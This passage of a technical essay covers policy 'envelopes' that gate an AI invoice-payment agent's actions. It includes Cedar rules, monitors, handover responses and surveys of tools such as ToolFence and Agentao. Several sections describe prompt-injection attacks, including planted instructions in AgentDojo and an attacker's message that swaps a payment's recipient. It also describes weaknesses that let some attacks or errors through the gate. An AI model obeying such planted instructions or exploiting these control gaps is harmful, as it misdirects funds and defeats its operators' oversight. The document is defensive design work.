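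The violation rates depend on how you read the policy. Without the gate, the airline agent's rate is 36.8% if a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, and 66.3% if it can't. The gate helps under either reading, but somebody has to decide which one the company meant.

The compiled rules still have several errors. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights but does allow cabin upgrades on them. The compiled rule blocks both. The handwritten rules contain the same mistake, so in one comparison they matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, including the wrong ones. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses that the compiler had missed.

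During development, NOMOS also compiled a telephone company's rule backwards. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. This kind of replay is good at finding rules that block too much, but it won't find rules that block too little or show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

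Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against planted instructions in AgentDojo, with policies they wrote themselves. In the banking tasks, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent responded to an attack by paying somebody who was already in the account's history, which the policy allowed. The invoice agent's list of approved suppliers has the same weakness. In the workplace chat tasks, the gate also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 90.5% without the gate. The rules allowed an action only if the user had named its target, and much of the legitimate work involved names the agent had found by reading.

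### Does the company still need an expert?

AWS says people of any technical background can import written policies into AgentCore. It also warns that validation doesn't confirm that a policy means what its author intended, and recommends that the document's owner compare each policy with its source sentence. That is good advice, but the owner of a finance manual would need to know Cedar quite well to see why a permit policy is a risky translation of a ban. NOMOS also needs an expert to prepare its list of conditions.

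The translators save a lot of typing, and they can make the experts' work easier to divide. For the invoice agent, accountants could list a few dozen payments and the decision they expect for each before anyone runs the translator. They would know that 500 euros is allowed and 501 isn't, and that the daily total shouldn't reset with a new session. They probably wouldn't think of a missing incident status or a second permit policy, so someone who knows how the policy engine works has to supply those cases.

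## What would an agent envelope format take from each?

The company could now enforce all five rules for its invoice agent, but they would be scattered across a Cedar policy, a payment counter, a ledger monitor and a finance manual. An envelope format would put them in one file. To get one, the company could extend a policy language, compile an ODD-style document into policies, or adopt a language made for agents.

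### Three designs

Companies would extend a policy language by leaving Cedar as it is and agreeing on a schema with names such as `ledgerAsOf` and `incidentStatus`. The tools to enforce and analyse such rules already exist. Millstone and colleagues built something similar on top of Cedar. In their system, whoever is responsible for a data source writes an owner policy that limits what any agent may do. A separate agent policy can only tighten those limits, so the team that builds an agent can't add a permission that the owner withheld.

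The main objection is that an envelope contains much besides decisions. A Cedar schema can specify an attribute's type, but it has no field for the attribute's unit or maximum age, or for what to do after a refusal. Authors can put these in annotations, but Cedar ignores annotations, so two companies' software could treat the same annotation differently. One possible reply is that every format needs software to act on such fields, and that shared tests can show whether two programs treat them the same way.

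Under the ODD approach, the company would write its limits in a document based on a taxonomy for agents, and a compiler would translate that document into Cedar or Rego. Accountants, the gateway and the monitor would then share one file, and the company could change policy engines without rewriting the limits.

An agent envelope format could also let developers generate tests from the file. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) define an envelope with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and a level of autonomy. They derive it from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts and rules, and use both to generate test scenarios, including cases just above and below numerical limits. Their scenarios covered 48.3% of a list of regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built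 around invented users. The advantage over simply prompting a language model for scenarios wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so it's unclear how much the ontology helps.

The objection to compiling is that the gateway no longer enforces the text that people review. A faulty compiler could drop a rule, just as VeriODD drops the metre. But if the format allows only a few kinds of rule, the compiler can be small, and engineers can check its output against a handwritten policy for containment in both directions.

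Languages made for agents, such as Sapien and Agenra, can follow a task from step to step. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and an attacker's message supplies a different account. Both payments use the same tool and amount, but ToolFence blocks the attacker's version because it has recorded that the recipient must come from the bill. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of longer attacks, the rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%.

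These languages mostly describe a single task, but the company's limits apply to every task. A task policy can work inside a standing envelope that holds those limits, so that a payment has to satisfy both. The languages are also new, and each needs its own engine.

The compiled document looks like the best choice for the invoice agent because it can hold the fields that a policy language leaves to other software. Cedar can still make the decisions.

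### An envelope for the invoice agent

This file is the author's sketch, not an existing format.

```
envelope: invoice-payments
version: 1.0.0
owner: head-of-finance
valid_until: 2027-03-31
taxonomy: finance-agents-0.1
default: outside

attributes:
  amount:
    {type: integer, unit: EUR_cent, range: 1..10000000,
     source: tool_call, max_age: none, if_absent: refuse}
  currency:
    {type: enum, unit: none, range: [EUR],
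     source: tool_call, max_age: none, if_absent: refuse}
  supplier:
    {type: supplier_id, unit: none, range: supplier_register,
     source: tool_call, max_age: none, if_absent: refuse}
  approved_suppliers:
    {type: set of supplier_id, unit: none, range: supplier_register,
     source: finance_database, max_age: 10 min, if_absent: refuse}
  total_24h:
    {type: integer, unit: EUR_cent, range: 0..20000000,
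     source: payment_counter, max_age: 0 s, if_absent: refuse}
  ledger_as_of:
    {type: timestamp, unit: UTC, range: not in the future,
     source: ledger_service, max_age: 1 min, if_absent: pause}
  incident_status:
    {type: enum, unit: none, range: [open, closed],
     source: incident_server, max_age: 30 s, if_absent: pause}

rules:
  R1: {kind: permission, breach: refer,
       require: amount <= 500 EUR}
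  R2: {kind: permission, breach: refuse,
       require: total_24h <= 2000 EUR}
  R3: {kind: permission, breach: refuse,
       require: supplier in approved_suppliers}
  R4: {kind: condition, breach: pause,
       require: now - ledger_as_of <= 15 min}
  R5: {kind: condition, breach: hand_over,
       require: incident_status == closed}

responses:
  refuse: block this payment and tell the agent which rule it broke
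  refer: block this payment and send the invoice to a clerk to pay
  pause: block all payments, discard prepared ones, and match the
    invoices again once R4 and R5 hold
  hand_over: block all payments and give the on-call accountant a
    list of paid, uncertain and unpaid invoices; a person restarts
```

A range defines the values that make sense, while a rule defines the values the company allows. An 800-euro payment is within the range but breaks Rule 1. The range excludes a payment of minus 900 euros, which would otherwise satisfy Rule 1 and lower the running total.

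`total_24h` includes the payment being checked, because the counter reserves the amount first. `ledger_as_of` is the time at which the agent's own copy of the ledger was correct. If the file used the time of the accounting system's latest update instead, an agent with an old copy would pass the check. The `max_age` of `ledger_as_of` separately limits how long ago the gateway can have asked for the timestamp.

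Rule 1 has no exceptions for approved payments. A clerk pays the 800-euro invoice, so the agent itself never pays more than 500 euros.

| Field | Tradition that supplies it |
|---|---|
| `type` | both |
| `unit`, `range` | driving |
| `source` | agent security, especially ToolFence |
| `max_age` | neither, new in this sketch |
| `if_absent` | policy languages, where authors write it as a condition |
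| `taxonomy` | driving |
| `default` | both: restrictive mode in an ODD, refusal by default in Cedar |
| `kind: permission` | policy languages |
| `kind: condition` | driving |
| `require` | both |
| `breach`, `responses` | driving for the fallback, agent software for referral to a person |
| `envelope`, `version`, `owner`, `valid_until` | ordinary document control |

The driving formats probably have no `max_age` because a car's sensors report many times a second, but an agent may depend on a server queried once an hour.

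### Compiling the file by hand

In Cedar, the file becomes one broad permission and five bans. These are the permission and the ban for Rule 1:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
);

@id("R1")
forbid (
    principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
unless { context has amountCents && context.amountCents <= 50000 };
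```

The ban names the agent, so a clerk who uses the same gateway can still pay larger invoices. The other bans differ only in their labels and conditions:

| Rule | Condition after `unless` | Work for other software |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `context has totalCents && context.totalCents <= 200000` | keep and reserve the running total |
| 3 | `resource in SupplierList::"approved"` | supply the current list |
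| 4 | `context has now && context has ledgerAsOf && context.now.durationSince(context.ledgerAsOf) <= duration("15m")` | supply the clock and a trusted timestamp |
| 5 | `context has incidentStatus && context.incidentStatus == "closed"` | query the incident server |

Cedar returns a list of the bans that applied, so the gateway can look up the right response in the envelope. If all five rules were conditions of the permission instead, a refusal would come with an empty list. When a payment breaks several rules, the gateway should choose the strictest response, so a handover takes precedence over a referral.

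Only Rule 2 needs a counter. The counter has to release its reservation whenever Cedar denies a payment. Otherwise an 800-euro request that breaks Rule 1 would use up 800 euros of the daily limit without any money leaving the account.

Before querying Cedar, the gateway checks each value's source, type, range and age. It leaves out any value that fails and applies the response specified under `if_absent`. The `has` tests are a backup in case the gateway continues by mistake. The gateway should also refuse any payment for which Cedar reports an error.

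The Cedar version leaves out much of the file. The unit appears only in names such as `amountCents`, and the gateway has to handle the source, maximum age and responses. The distinction between a permission and an operating condition is also lost, because all five rules become bans on a payment. The compiler therefore has to send Rules 4 and 5 to a monitor as well as to Cedar.

Rego can preserve more. A policy can return the set of broken rules, with one line for each:

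```
broken contains "R5" if not input.incident_status == "closed"
```

With this line, a missing status counts as a broken rule, which is the safe result. The company can also load the envelope into OPA as data, so the policy reads the response from the file and returns it. But it would then lose Cedar's analysis of the rules.

### What happens outside the envelope

After a gateway refuses a payment, the agent keeps running and may try the next invoice. That's fine if the payment was refused because the supplier was unapproved, but not if it was refused because the ledger was stale, since the agent would base every later payment on the same old data.

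A car that leaves its ODD has to reach a minimal risk condition, such as being safely stopped at the roadside. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, applies this idea to AI agents. Its design blocks the parts of a plan that lie outside the ODD and triggers a minimal risk condition when the agent leaves the ODD. The paper gives the example of a robot that could get through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours.

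A robot can usually stop and wait, but shutting down the invoice agent may leave a payment on its way to the bank and nobody sure which invoices are left. In a safe state for this agent, every payment would therefore have a settled outcome and someone would know what remains to be done.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs an agent and controls its tools. For each tool call, the software chooses between allow, prompt and deny. A call that triggers a prompt runs if a person approves it. When a call is denied, the model receives a message telling it not to retry the action by other means. Later calls must pass the same permission check, so the check doesn't rely on the model obeying that message.

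Agentao checks its fixed safety bans first, then any bans for the current run, then the company's own rules, and applies the first of those that matches. If nothing matches, it allows the call unless the tool is set to require confirmation. The company should therefore put Rule 5 among the bans for the run, where a permission can't override it.

An Agentao rule can decide only about the current call. It cannot pause a task or hand it over. The company could build those responses from other Agentao features, which let surrounding software cancel a task and save a session for later. For example, a monitor could cancel the agent's work when an incident opens. Jin and colleagues describe replaying the log to diagnose an irreversible action, but they don't describe a way to roll one back.

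Conditions can also change while a person decides whether to approve a call. In Agentao's published procedure, an approved call goes ahead without a second permission check, so a payment could go out during an incident that began while the call was awaiting approval. Software that requests approval should repeat the permission check after approval is given. It also has to handle requests that nobody answers. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a held call expires and counts as denied.

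The envelope has no "undo" response because the agent can't rely on getting money back. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mostly by reversibility. Writing a case note is reversible, blocking a card is partly reversible, and executing a payment is irreversible. An agent that edits records could have an undo response if its log kept the old values and nobody had acted on the new ones.

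A handover depends on the person who receives it. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system become slow and approve things by reflex. They propose measuring how long the person takes to respond and gain control, what information the person receives, and what the agent does during the delay. For the invoice agent, this means rehearsing the handover with the accountant who is on call.

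### Three situations

| | Ordinary payment | Stale ledger | Incident during a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 300 euros | 300 euros | 45 euros |
| 24-hour total with this payment | 1,500 euros | 300 euros | 630 euros |
| Supplier | approved | approved | approved |
| Age of ledger copy | 2 minutes | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Incident status | closed | closed | open |
| Broken rule | none | Rule 4 | Rule 5 |
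| Response | pay | pause | hand over |

For the ordinary payment, the counter raises the total from 1,200 to 1,500 euros and reserves the amount. The gateway checks the values, Cedar returns Allow, and the tool pays. When the bank confirms the payment, the counter makes the reservation final.

In the original case, the ledger was stale and the company paid a supplier twice. With this envelope, the monitor would have paused the agent about 15 minutes after the connection failed. If the monitor had failed too, the gateway would still have blocked the second payment.

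The agent may have prepared some payments before the pause. If the gateway held them and sent them once the connection returned, the ledger copy would be fresh and all five rules would pass, so the company could still pay the supplier twice. The `pause` response therefore discards prepared payments and has the agent match the invoices again using the new copy, which shows that the office has already paid this supplier's invoice by hand.

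In the last situation, the agent is paying forty invoices of 45 euros each. Twelve payments have gone through and the thirteenth is on its way to the bank when an incident opens. The gateway accepts a status up to 30 seconds old, so it may let another payment through before it reads the new status. If it has read the new status by the time the agent requests the fourteenth payment, Cedar denies the request and the handover begins.

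The payment software queries the bank about the thirteenth payment and keeps its reservation until the bank replies. The accountant receives a list showing twelve invoices paid, one uncertain and twenty-seven unpaid. The agent doesn't try to recover the twelve payments, but the accountant may want to check the latest ones, because an incident often begins before anyone reports it. Once the incident closes, Rule 5 holds again, but the agent stays stopped until a person restarts it.

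### Formats that already exist

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a JSON document that accompanies each deployed agent. A card has a version number, an owner and optional validity dates. Each of its rules specifies a subject, action, resource, condition and effect (allow, deny or require escalation). The card also lists the evidence to log and a plan for undoing a change.

The conditions are plain strings. One rule for a bank's payment agent includes the test `amount <= 2000`. The card covers a British payment system, so the amount is presumably in pounds, but the card's validator can't check that. Time-limited exceptions have a similar problem. Their durations end in m, h, d or y, so `3m` could mean three minutes or three months.

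The card's three printed rules also leave gaps. The rule that allows payments stops at 2,000, while the escalation rule has an amount limit only for first-time recipients. A low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known recipient therefore matches neither of these rules, nor the rule that denies payments. Mavračić presents these as selected rules, so the full card may cover the case. Structured conditions would let a solver search for such gaps automatically.

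ToolFence is much more precise about where values come from. Its tool manifest, which a person or trusted software has reviewed, records each tool's operation, its effect (such as reading, deleting or moving money) and its sensitive arguments. For each task, a language model proposes capabilities, which are narrow permissions to call a tool. A sensitive argument must match a value from the user's request or a trusted record, or come from the output of a named tool. The controller replaces the model's description of a tool's effect with the one in the manifest, so it still treats a payment as a payment if the model labels it a read.

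| Field in the sketch | Policy Cards | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | free text in conditions | from the tool's schema |
| `unit` | none | none |
| `range` | written into conditions | none |
| `source` | evidence to log | specified for each argument |
| `max_age` | none | output must come from the current session |
| `if_absent` | written into conditions | refuse if the source tool hasn't run |
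| response | allow, deny, escalate | allow, deny, review |
| `version`, `owner` | yes | permissions belong to one task |

The session limit in ToolFence wouldn't enforce Rule 4, because an agent can read the ledger at six and still be in the same session at ten. Rule 1 doesn't fit well either. A capability ties the amount to particular values or leaves it free, so it can't directly express "at most 500 euros". When a task needs a step that no capability covers, a separate language model can approve a new capability. That is useful for an unexpected file search, but a company wouldn't want a model to raise its payment limit.

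An example from Agentao shows why `source` should be a separate field. The software sends a reply to a customer if the confidence is at least 0.9, and the model supplies that confidence as an argument of the tool call. An envelope would list the source as `tool_call`, and a reviewer could then ask why the model is allowed to supply the number used to authorize its own action.

The Profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose are evidence about a deployed agent, not rules for a gateway. A Profile records what the agent may do, under what conditions and controls, and how well this has been tested. It also lists the changes that void it, such as a new kind of action or a new model that could behave differently. An envelope format could include a similar list, because an envelope's limits might stay the same while the agent they apply to changes completely.

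### A taxonomy that agents could share

No published work seems to apply OpenODD itself to software agents, although a company may have tried it privately. Little in the format's aims would prevent this. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* calls for a format that people and machines can read, and that users can search, exchange, extend and measure against. None of these requirements is specific to roads, although the taxonomies are.

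Several authors have borrowed the idea of an ODD but not the format. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an ODD taxonomy for AI systems in general, with categories such as a system's users. It argues that most audits examine a system's general properties without considering where the system will operate.

Hsu and colleagues go further for finance, where they say no shared framework exists. They list 52 possible uses of agents in nine lines of business, and define an agent's ODD by its use, data, customers, jurisdiction and how serious a failure would be. This helps a bank describe what an agent is for. But two banks could both list "payments" and still measure the age of a ledger differently, so a program couldn't compare their limits on ledger age.

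IETF's *ADL* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not a standard, could hold such attributes. It describes agents in JSON, and separate profiles can add requirements for a particular field of work without changing the core format. The February version groups permissions by the part of a computer system they concern, such as the network or the file system. A finance profile could add ledgers and incidents.

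A first taxonomy for agents could be short. Many agents depend on the age of their data, the status of security incidents, their spending so far and whether a person is available to take over. Companies could agree on names, types and units for these attributes and put finance-specific ones, such as suppliers and ledgers, in an extension. ISO similarly lets engineers add their own attributes to the road taxonomy.
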